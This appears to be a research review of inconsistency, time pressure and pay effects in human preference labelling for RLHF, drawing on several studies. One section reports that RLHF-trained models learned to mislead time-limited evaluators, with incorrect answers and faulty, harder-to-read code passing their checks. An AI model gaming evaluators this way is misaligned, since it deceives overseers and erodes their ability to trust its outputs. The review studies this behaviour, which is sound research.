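Each side is right about different pairs. Removing a dissenting label does little harm when the answer can be checked, or when the developer has set the criterion and told the annotators, as in the Hopper instructions. This covers most of mathematics and code, and also matters of policy. A company that has decided its model will refuse certain requests does not need to learn that some annotators would have complied. But when users want different things however clear the instructions are, removing dissent makes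 the reward model confidently wrong about what many of them want. Style disagreements, the most common kind Zhang and colleagues found, are mostly of this type.

Researchers need several labels per pair, and a record of who gave each one, to distinguish noise from real differences in taste. Many large datasets have neither. With such a record, researchers can check whether an annotator who preferred the shorter answer in one pair also does so in others, and whether they choose it again when shown the same pair a week later. If they don't choose it again, their dissent is poor evidence of a lasting taste.

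## Inconsistency within one annotator

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, includes a small test of whether annotators repeat their own choices. Ten annotators judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Agreement was 74% on pairs where they had first called one response "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better, although with so few comparisons this gap could be due to chance.

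If each label is flipped independently with probability $\epsilon$, two labels for the same pair differ with probability $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$. Agreement of 68% then corresponds to a flip rate of 20%, not 32%, because a flip on either occasion can produce a contradiction.

### Four tests for contradictions

The simplest test of an annotator's consistency is to repeat an item. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of an annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the annotator doesn't remember the earlier answer. By their calculation, 5% repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but too few to rank the others. An annotator whose true consistency is 80% could easily score 70% or 90%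 on 20 repeats.

Repeating an item exposes only answers that change. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will answer every exact repeat the same way, as will one who always picks the longer response when the instructions ask for the more accurate one. Swapping the two sides exposes only the left-clicking habit. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) ran this swap test on people by showing them 15 pairs of responses for each instruction and the same 15 pairs in reverse order.

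Researchers can also combine a delay with a swap. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. People can evidently give stable answers to some questions about a pair of responses. However, these annotators rated similarity rather than preference, and on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

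A framing test asks an annotator the same question twice in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking whether a response is helpful and then whether it assists the user effectively. Asking whether a response is "accurate" and then whether it is "accurate and complete" would not be a fair test, because the second question adds a requirement. The test's weakness is that the researcher has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing, and annotators may reasonably see a difference that the researcher missed.

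The last test checks for cycles, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* recommends it as a cheaper alternative to repeating items, because researchers can run it on labels from a single session. The annotator must have compared all three pairs separately. The rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT cannot contain cycles, however carelessly someone ranked the responses, because a ranking puts them all in one order.

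Unreliable annotators also often produce no cycles. Comparing three responses in pairs takes three forced choices, which have eight possible combinations of answers. Only two of these are cycles, so an annotator who clicks at random produces no cycle 75% of the time. For an annotator with a fixed order of preference and a flip rate of $\epsilon$, the chance of a cycle is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, half the chance of a contradiction on a repeated item. An annotator who judges one pair by accuracy, the next by tone and the third by length can also produce a cycle while applying each criterion correctly.

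None of the four tests can detect an annotator who consistently reads a word like "helpful" differently from the researchers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for such differences through interviews and comparisons between groups of annotators.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People give these answers, called *non-attitudes*, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers to the same questions. Survey results can also change sharply when the survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

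A *constructed preference* is one that people form while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can depend on how researchers ask the question. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. The two answers ranked the gambles in opposite orders, though neither answer was careless.

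Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences can still be useful for training. If an annotator prefers response A in 75% of the contexts where they might see the pair, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a modest difference in reward. But they are concerned that the model cannot distinguish such a preference from answers that depend on wording or position, or from answers that reflect no preference at all.

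Truly random answers may be the least harmful of these. Over many similar pairs they split evenly, so the reward model learns that the responses are about equally good, which fairly represents an annotator who has no preference. Answers given out of habit, without a preference, do not cancel out this way. Shuffling which response appears on which side evens out a habit of clicking left, but an annotator who habitually picks the longer response still teaches the reward model to favour length.

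### Evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of answer in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations between people and language models. Participants rated up to four models' responses to their opening message, and then two responses from their favourite model at each later turn. They used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and, as *PRISM-X* (2026) explains, could not see the underlying score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), participants rated the harmfulness of prompts rather than responses, from 0 to 100.

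The researchers searched each dataset for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

They also report a median rate per annotator, which is 56.4% for PRISM. This median can exceed the rate pooled across pairs, because pooling gives more weight to annotators with more pairs. If one annotator has 9 inconsistencies in 90 pairs, and two others each have 3 in 5 pairs, the pooled rate is 15% and the median is 60%.

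In this case the two figures probably also come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold, includes 43,933 pairs from PRISM instead of 683. In this larger set, 54.9% of pairs are inconsistent, which is close to the median. Most of them are probably pairs of different responses to the same message, since the researchers matched pairs by the similarity of their prompts and participants rated several responses to each message. A participant who gives a good response 80 and a bad one 50 has not contradicted themselves. The smaller set has the same problem, since the prompts were identical in 135 of its 136 inconsistent pairs but the responses were identical in only 65.

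The PluriHarms figure also overstates inconsistency. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different ratings for four of those pairs. For example, they expected a question about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils to seem more harmful than one about how it records grades. By the definitions in the appendix, annotators rated the prompts more than 15 points apart in the expected direction in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, and a later analysis in the paper counts these 106 as consistent.

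The threshold also inflates the count. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's paired ratings. If those differences are normally distributed around zero, about a third will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however large it is.

The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. The two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 observations. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

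Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot explain such cases, because the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks and the rest rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. Large differences were rare (5%) on two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. But the average rating for both questions was 6.2, so even a careless annotator who knew they were harmless was unlikely to rate them very differently. For the reactor prompts, where 24% of annotators differed by more than 30 points, the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. That gap suggests many annotators found the first prompt more dangerous, although one researcher had judged the two equivalent.

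### Sorting the contradictions in PRISM

To find out what causes contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues read 44 pairs in PRISM in which the prompt, response and model were the same, and assigned each pair to one of four categories.

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example of one annotator's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
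| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misread response | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases are contradictions, included in the table because their scores were at least 15 points apart, so the result does not mean that 57% of PRISM ratings, or of preference labels in general, are non-attitudes. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot show how common non-attitudes are. One annotator's three ratings of the "Hello" reply form three pairs, which may account for three of the 25 cases.

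The researchers are encouraged that the categories closely follow the subject matter. All 18 contradictions on greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, while most of those on value-laden subjects were classified as constructed preferences. But the researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about it, so greetings were bound to fall into that category. The annotator may instead have been satisfied with the greeting each time but not known where on the slider to rate a satisfactory greeting.

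It is also unclear how many of the 44 cases show a change over time. PRISM's later turns present two responses from the same model, and for a message like "Thank you" these can easily be identical. Some participants may therefore have rated the two copies differently on the same screen, perhaps assuming they were supposed to find a difference.

Both datasets use ratings, so neither shows directly how often people reverse a choice between two responses. A person's use of the scale can drift without any change in what they prefer. Someone who rates two responses 90 and 40, and later rates them 70 and 30, prefers the first response both times. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image judgments, illustrates how loosely people use rating scales. The share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another, and annotators' rankings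 were more alike when they compared images in pairs than when they rated them. But when two responses are close in quality, a small drift in either judgment is enough to reverse a forced choice.

### What filtering inconsistent annotators changes

The paper claims that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. This analysis measures inconsistency in a different way, which requires no repeated or equivalent items.

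Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the theme labels on which all three models agreed. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected from the same number of prompts picked at random from everything that person had rated. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across prompts in general, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

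The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, who called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

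The paper does not show how these counts produce 18.6%. Seventeen reversals would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the second calculation is right, filtering out the less consistent half of the annotators reverses only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing panels from a random half would probably reverse some verdicts too, especially for prompts with average ratings near 50, but the appendix does not include this comparison.

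A larger problem is that annotators can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Suppose a strict annotator rates five prompts about violence 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient one rates them 30, 50, 70, 80 and 95. Both rate each prompt as at least as bad as the one before it. The variances are 16 and 520, so if both annotators' ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the lenient one appears more than 30 times as inconsistent.

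The strict annotator's ratings are at the top of the scale, where they can't spread out. This ceiling effect would create a negative correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating even if everyone were equally reliable. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale for everything, but not for people who rate harmless prompts near 0 and all violent ones near 100. The appendices do not test for a ceiling effect, so the correlation of −0.65 is poor evidence that unreliable people are more permissive.

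The ratio also depends only weakly on the annotator. In the paper's statistical model, differences between annotators account for about a ninth of the variation that the predictors leave unexplained, and differences between themes account for about half. Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics barely predicted the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers cannot screen out inconsistency by recruiting a certain kind of person.

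The filtered labels differ from the originals, but the analysis does not show that they are more accurate. If the ratio partly measures leniency, a developer who filters by it gives strict annotators more influence while believing the filter has removed noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

### Defending a choice they did not make

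Annotators' explanations of their choices may not show whether they have real preferences, because people often give reasons that had little to do with their choice. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

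Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested what happens when a labelling program misreports an annotator's choice. Fifty people from the recruitment site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from the Anthropic dataset. After some choices, participants saw a new page with a single response, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify selecting it. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap *choice blindness*. In the original choice blindness experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps at the time.

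Wu's 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them objected to none. Language models then compared each written justification with the two responses, without being told whether the participant had detected the swap.

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
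| Reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| General praise that would fit either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant was asked why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the response that correctly mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other response, which claimed that Lucifer itself was a planet, and they praised it as specific and accurate. A written reason therefore doesn't prove that the annotator preferred that response, or even checked its facts. General praise such as "Good response" is no more useful, because an annotator could write it about anything.

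When participants did not object but gave specific reasons, 62% of those reasons (69 of 111) fitted the response they had originally chosen. This suggests that many of them remembered something specific about that response. Some may have noticed the swap and assumed it was a fault in the website. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards, including nine who had not objected to any. The 9% rate therefore measures how often people objected, and they probably noticed swaps more often than that.

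Wu treats the undetected swaps as evidence that preference labels are unstable. The experiment does not test this directly, because participants never chose between the same two responses again. Someone can forget which response they picked and still pick it every time they see the pair. The page also showed only one response, whereas many labelling programs keep both on screen. Ordinary labelling programs record the original click, so choice blindness alone does not put wrong labels into a dataset. But it does make asking annotators to confirm or explain their choices an unreliable way to catch recording errors.

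### An interface that helps annotators settle their criteria

Some contradictions arise because annotators are still working out what matters to them. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he assumed the robot could not pick it up again. He changed his priorities after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. His early and late labels could then contradict each other even though he had a reason for each.

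Lyu and colleagues built a labelling program to help annotators stay consistent. It marks key moments in each video and highlights features unusual compared with other videos, such as the arm's speed or how close it comes to other objects. It starts with pairs that differ in obvious ways, so annotators see the range of behaviour early. It also checks their consistency as they work, encouraging them when they do well and suggesting a break when they contradict themselves.

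In an experiment with 42 people, half used this program and half used a plain one that showed two videos side by side. Each person labelled 105 different pairs, plus 10 repeats. Users of the plain program gave the same answer on 79% of repeats, and users of the new program on 89%. If flips are independent and equally likely on every pair, the flip rate was about 12% with the plain program and 6% with the new one. Labelling took 39% longer with the new program, averaging 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350.

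The two groups' confidence in their labels did not differ significantly, with average ratings of 4.8 and 5.3 out of 7, so even the less consistent group was fairly confident. Ten repeats per person are enough to compare the groups, but not to identify unreliable individuals. If everyone using the plain program had the same underlying consistency, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points in their scores, and the actual figure was 15.

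The experiment can't show which part of the program helped. The highlighted features may have improved people's judgment, but the program also alerted them to inconsistent answers, which gave them a reason to watch for repeats and remember what they had answered. It also chose and ordered the pairs differently, so its users may have had easier ones. More consistent labels aren't necessarily closer to what people would have wanted without help. An annotator who relies on the highlighted features may contradict themselves less often because the program's designers have, in effect, suggested what to look for.

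## What a response deadline does to the labels

The labelling program by Lyu and colleagues made annotators slower but more consistent. Many labelling projects instead push annotators to work faster, with countdown timers, pay per item or penalties for slow work. Hurried annotators may choose more randomly, judge by features they can see quickly, such as length or fluent writing, or use the "can't tell" button differently.

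### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the *drift-diffusion model*. It treats a choice between A and B as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. At each moment the total moves a little, partly towards the option the person prefers and partly at random. In questions of taste, this evidence comes from internal sources, as *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* explains. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold $+a$, and B when it reaches $-a$.

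The average speed at which the total moves towards the preferred option is the drift, $v$, which represents the strength of the preference. The threshold $a$ represents caution, because a person with a higher threshold waits for more evidence before answering. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability of choosing the preferred option is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}},$$

and the average time taken is

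$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

Suppose an annotator has a moderate preference, $v = 0.5$, and a threshold of 1. They pick their preferred response 73% of the time and take 0.92 time units on average. If they lower the threshold to 0.5, they take 0.24 time units on average but pick their preferred response only 62% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other strengths of preference.

| Strength of preference ($v$) | Preferred option chosen, $a = 1$ | Average time, $a = 1$ | Preferred option chosen, $a = 0.5$ | Average time, $a = 0.5$ |
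|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 52% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 88% | 0.19 |

Time pressure has little effect on labels for the weakest preferences, because annotators were close to guessing anyway. Among the preferences in the table, it reduces accuracy most at $v = 1$, where a careful annotator would usually have answered correctly.

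The formula for $P$ is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference of $2av$. If every annotator halves their threshold, the reward model learns differences half as large but, given enough labels, still ranks the outputs in the same order. If some pairs get more care than others, the learned differences are no longer comparable. For example, if careful annotators compare A with B and hurried ones with half the threshold compare B with C, an equally strong preference looks half as large in the second pair.

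In the example with $v = 0.5$, one careful label is slightly more accurate than a majority vote of five hasty labels and takes less time. The majority vote picks the preferred response 72% of the time and takes 1.22 time units in total, compared with 0.92 for the careful label. The hasty labels also require five people to read both responses instead of one.

### Timeouts and last-moment guesses

An annotator can respond to a deadline by lowering the threshold, or they can keep the same threshold and sometimes run out of time. If they keep it, the answers they give before the deadline are as accurate in the simple model above as they would have been without one, because the time they take on a given pair is unrelated to whether they choose the response they prefer. With $v = 0.5$, a threshold of 1 and a deadline of 1 time unit, the annotator fails to answer 34% of the time and picks the preferred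 response in 73% of the answers they do give. If the program requires an answer and the annotator flips a coin when time runs out, the rate falls to 65%.

Timeouts are more common on hard pairs. With the same threshold and deadline, the annotator runs out of time on 37% of pairs with a weak preference ($v = 0.1$) and 7% of pairs with a strong one ($v = 2$). Pairs with long responses also time out more often, even when the choice is easy, because reading them uses up the time. The reward model is therefore trained on fewer hard pairs and fewer long responses than the project set out to collect.

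The missing labels can make a dataset look more reliable than it is. Suppose two annotators label a set of pairs, half with $v = 0.1$ and half with $v = 2$. They agree on 73% of the pairs without a deadline, and on 82% of the pairs that both answer with the deadline, although neither has become a better judge. Krippendorff's alpha can be computed with missing labels, which *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) calls a major advantage, but it doesn't correct for the labels being missing mostly from the hard pairs.

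Psychologists often discard unanswered trials. *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions*, a study of choices between snacks, dropped the 2.0% of trials in which participants made no choice and the 1.4% in which they answered in under 200 milliseconds, which the researchers considered too fast for a deliberate decision. Dropping so few trials is unlikely to change the results much, but discarding more than a third of the close pairs, as in the example above, could.

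### Choices made within 750 milliseconds

Researchers have long used the drift-diffusion model to study memory and perception, and more recently to study choices based on value, according to *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*. Milosavljevic and colleagues concluded that the model can account for the accuracy and timing of such choices under high and low time pressure. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, cites their work.

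However, people under a deadline do not seem to keep the same threshold throughout a choice. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Vassena and colleagues in which 22 people each made 160 choices between two bundles. Each bundle contained two abstract images that participants had learned to associate with values between 10 and 80 cents. They had 750 milliseconds to choose a bundle and then received the value of one of its two images, picked at random. If they missed the deadline, they received nothing for that trial.

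A model with fixed thresholds predicted a long tail of slow answers that did not appear in the data. Ritz and colleagues got a much better fit when they let the threshold fall over time. Tests on simulated data showed that their method of comparing models was somewhat biased towards falling thresholds, but the advantage in the real data was about ten times larger than this bias. A rival model with a separate evidence total for each option fitted even better, and it also included a falling threshold.

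If thresholds fall, the answers that arrive just before a deadline rest on less evidence than the early ones. A project that discards timeouts still keeps these weaker answers. This affects hard pairs most because they take longer, so the annotator decides when the threshold is already low. Vassena and colleagues concluded that people deliberately lower their threshold for hard choices. Ritz and colleagues showed that fitting a model with fixed thresholds can wrongly produce this result. Once they allowed for thresholds falling over time, the thresholds for hard choices were if anything higher.

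The same data suggest that people relied on a shortcut. Participants should have given both images in a bundle the same weight, since each was equally likely to pay out, but they gave the more valuable image about five times as much. With these weights, a bundle worth 80 and 10 cents ranks above one worth 60 and 50, although the first pays 10 cents less on average. Repeating items would probably not reveal this shortcut.

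The experiment had no group without a deadline, so it can't show whether time pressure caused the shortcut. Ritz and colleagues say only that the shortcut fits earlier work on how people divide their attention when time is short. Annotators comparing chatbot responses might take a similar shortcut and judge each response by its most impressive paragraph.

### Labelling a maze at three speeds

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) varied how long people had to label each move a program made. They were arguing for reading feedback from brain signals, and ran this experiment to measure how well people do with ordinary keys. Online workers watched the program move through a maze and pressed one key if a move was correct and another if it was wrong. The program moved every 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds, and each move was correct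 with probability 0.8. Workers saw the three speeds in random order.

The researchers excluded workers who had labelled fewer than half of the moves at a given speed. The table gives the share of moves that workers labelled correctly. The figures in brackets include the excluded workers.

| Time between moves | Accuracy on correct moves | Accuracy on wrong moves | Workers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
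| 1.5 seconds | 74.1% (56.6%) | 53.4% (41.5%) | 22 of 87 (25%) |
| 1.0 seconds | 69.8% (49.8%) | 52.6% (38.8%) | 28 of 91 (31%) |
| 0.5 seconds | 56.4% (34.9%) | 21.6% (14.1%) | 44 of 103 (43%) |

When the interval shrank from 1.5 to 1.0 seconds, the share of moves that the remaining workers labelled correctly fell only slightly, from about 70% to about 66%. At 0.5 seconds it fell to about 49%. Four in five moves were correct, so someone who pressed the "correct" key every time would have scored 80%.

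Random key presses can't fully explain the 21.6%, because guessing between two keys would give 50%. The figure may count unanswered moves as failures. Some workers probably also pressed a key too late, so the program assigned their answer to the next move. The average recorded response time at the fastest speed was about 0.2 seconds, close to the cut-off that the snack study used for answers too fast to be deliberate. If every answer had arrived one move late, workers would have labelled wrong moves correctly only about 20% of the time, because the preceding move was usually correct. A deadline can therefore cause a sound judgment to be recorded for the wrong item.

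The exclusions make the speeds harder to compare. At 0.5 seconds the filter removed 43% of workers, so the accuracy at that speed is for an unusually responsive group. The number of workers also differed between speeds before any exclusions, so not everyone completed all three.

The workers' reported discomfort was a poor guide to how much accuracy they lost after the first speed increase, though both comfort and accuracy fell sharply after the second. On a scale from 1 to 7, their comfort fell from 5.4 to 4.9 and then 3.9 as the game got faster. The share who believed they had labelled every move correctly fell from 40% to 26% and then 14%. After the slowest game, 64% predicted that an interval of 1.0 seconds would make them less accurate. Accuracy at that speed was about 4 percentage points lower on correct moves and less than 1 point lower on wrong ones.

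Each maze move had a right answer, and workers judged moves one at a time as they happened. An annotator who compares two written responses has to read them first, and may have no right answer to check their choice against. The experiment supports the general prediction that enough time pressure makes labels worse, but its figures do not apply to comparisons of text.

### Time limits on judging language models

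No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned different deadlines to people comparing language-model responses. In the closest work, everyone doing the same task had the same time limit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had people judge whether a model's outputs from before and after RLHF were correct. For questions about a long passage, 35 evaluators had 3 minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, after reading the model's choice and its argument. For programming problems, 10 students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

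RLHF barely improved the outputs, but the evaluators approved them more often. The table shows the share of all outputs that evaluators misjudged and the share of incorrect outputs that they accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | All outputs misjudged, before and after RLHF | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
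| Questions; preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison website | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The time limit must have mattered for the questions. The average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators had 3 minutes and used all of them. They could search the passage for relevant lines, but most could not have read it through, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before RLHF, their error rate was not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

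However, nobody can tell how much of the error came from the deadline without a comparison group of evaluators who had unlimited time. The correct answers came from panels of three to five people who worked without time limits. Differences between the evaluators and these panels could be due to the time available, the number of people, or the persuasive argument for one side that the evaluators had just read.

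Hasty labels also can't be the only reason that RLHF made the models more misleading. In the first row of the table, the reward model learned from people who had no time limit and had been told to do their best. The resulting policy still misled the evaluators, and their error rate rose by more than it did with the Chatbot Arena preferences. Giving annotators more time might therefore not have solved the problem. The comparison doesn't show that unhurried labels are worse, because the two reward models differed in other ways.

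For programs, Wen and colleagues based the reward on the quick checks people made. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. After training, some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote for them. The programs also became harder to read, so the evaluators depended more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) but made more mistakes.

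The study used models with about 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, so its error rates don't describe current systems. Reading speed has not changed, though. Two responses of 400 words each take over 3 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a label given after 30 seconds must be based on part of the text or on its appearance. Researchers can make this calculation for any labelling project without running an experiment if they know how long the annotators took, but often they don't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

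To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would need to assign time limits at random. Comparing fast labels with slow ones would not reveal the effect, even with recorded times, because annotators spend longer on hard pairs. The slow labels could therefore be less consistent even if the extra time improved them. The experiment could include repeated pairs to measure inconsistency, pairs in which one response contains a factual error, and pairs that differ mainly in length. If hurried annotators contradicted themselves more often but chose the longer response no more often, the deadline would be adding random errors. If they chose the longer response more often without contradicting themselves more, they would have switched to a simpler cue.

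### Abstaining under time pressure

A deadline could make annotators abstain more or less often. Clicking "can't tell" finishes a pair quickly, so annotators in a hurry may use it on responses they could have judged with more time. But recognising that two responses are incomparable may take longer than picking the one that looks better at first glance. An annotator who would have clicked "can't tell" after careful thought may then pick a response instead, or run out of time before answering.

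In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" option and not penalising annotators who use it. They suggest treating frequent use as a possible sign of ambiguous items or unclear criteria. Under a deadline, it may instead mean that annotators didn't have time to read. Projects can only investigate this if they store timeouts and "unsure" answers separately.

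Pay can discourage abstention even when the interface allows it. Wen and colleagues let the programming evaluators choose 50% confidence, which paid $2. An answer given with 100% confidence paid $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. An evaluator who ran out of time with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing with 100% confidence, but only $2 by choosing 50%. They discouraged the middle option deliberately, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as probabilities.

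### Pay, rejection and pace

An annotator can be in a hurry without a timer on the screen. Spending longer comparing two options often leads to a better choice, but it takes more effort, and someone paid per item earns less per hour. In the earlier example with $v = 0.5$, halving the threshold lets the annotator make almost four times as many decisions in the same time, though time spent reading would reduce this advantage.

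In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), students received a fixed 18 yuan, about $2.60, for each survey of 20 conversations that passed a quality check. For each conversation, they chose whether an assistant should look something up with a tool or answer directly, given three different lengths of time since the previous message. If they made all three choices for every conversation, they earned about 4 cents per choice.

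The researchers rejected surveys from students who seemed to answer randomly. Information becomes outdated as time passes, so they counted answers as inconsistent if a student chose the tool after a short gap but a direct answer after a much longer one. Random clicking would break this rule in about half of the conversations, but a student could finish just as fast without ever breaking it by choosing the tool every time.

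Workers also adjust their pace to avoid having their work rejected. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and excluded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. When a task required a minimum response time, 41.5% of workers said they spent the extra time on other things. One worker on a forum described a survey that threatened to reject people who answered too fast. They filled it in, then made lunch and checked their messages before submitting it, so the recorded time would make the work look unusually careful.

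A further 22.4% said that a requester (the person or organisation that posts a task) had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too fast. A rejected worker loses the payment and can also lose access to future tasks, because many requesters accept only workers with approval rates of 98% or 99%. Time limits can also waste good work. One respondent described putting a lot of effort into a task, then running out of time to submit it. These losses probably affect careful workers and long items most, much like the timeouts in the drift-diffusion model.

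Higher pay does not necessarily slow people down. One worker said that very high pay makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. Huang and colleagues recommend paying around $15 an hour and not rejecting work because of how long it took, unless no human could have done it that fast. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend flagging unusually fast labels for review. The two recommendations are compatible if a fast answer leads to a review and not to an automatic loss of pay.

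Most respondents to the survey considered task timers and time estimates well calibrated. The survey relies on self-reports and covered only workers in the United States. The task closed after the first 207 responses, so the sample may over-represent people who are on the site often or respond quickly. The percentages are better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

### Fast and tired annotators

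An annotator who works fast may still be careful. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. They answered six questions about each pair, with no option to call a tie, and had a week to finish. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers describe the fastest student as a clear outlier in speed but kept that student's labels, partly because the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace.

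Each pair contained about 1,000 words. To read both stories in 108 seconds, the student would have had to read more than 550 words a minute, and would have had no time left for the six questions. That is over twice the ordinary reading speed, though a practised reader may manage it by skimming.

The researchers' other reason for keeping the labels was that removing this student changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, while removing some of the slower students changed them by up to 4.1. This is weak evidence of careful work, because a careless annotator would usually pass the same test. Across all seven students, 55.2% of the overall preferences went to the model trained for reasoning. If one of the seven had flipped a coin for every pair, removing that person would be expected to shift the figure by less than 1 point. The test identifies people whose preferences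 are far from the average, such as the student who chose the reasoning model 80% of the time.

Each of the seven students received $100 regardless of speed. Judging by the median times, the fastest earned about $56 an hour and the slowest about $14. A flat fee for a fixed number of pairs therefore rewards speed as pay per item does, but it gives annotators no reason to take on extra pairs.

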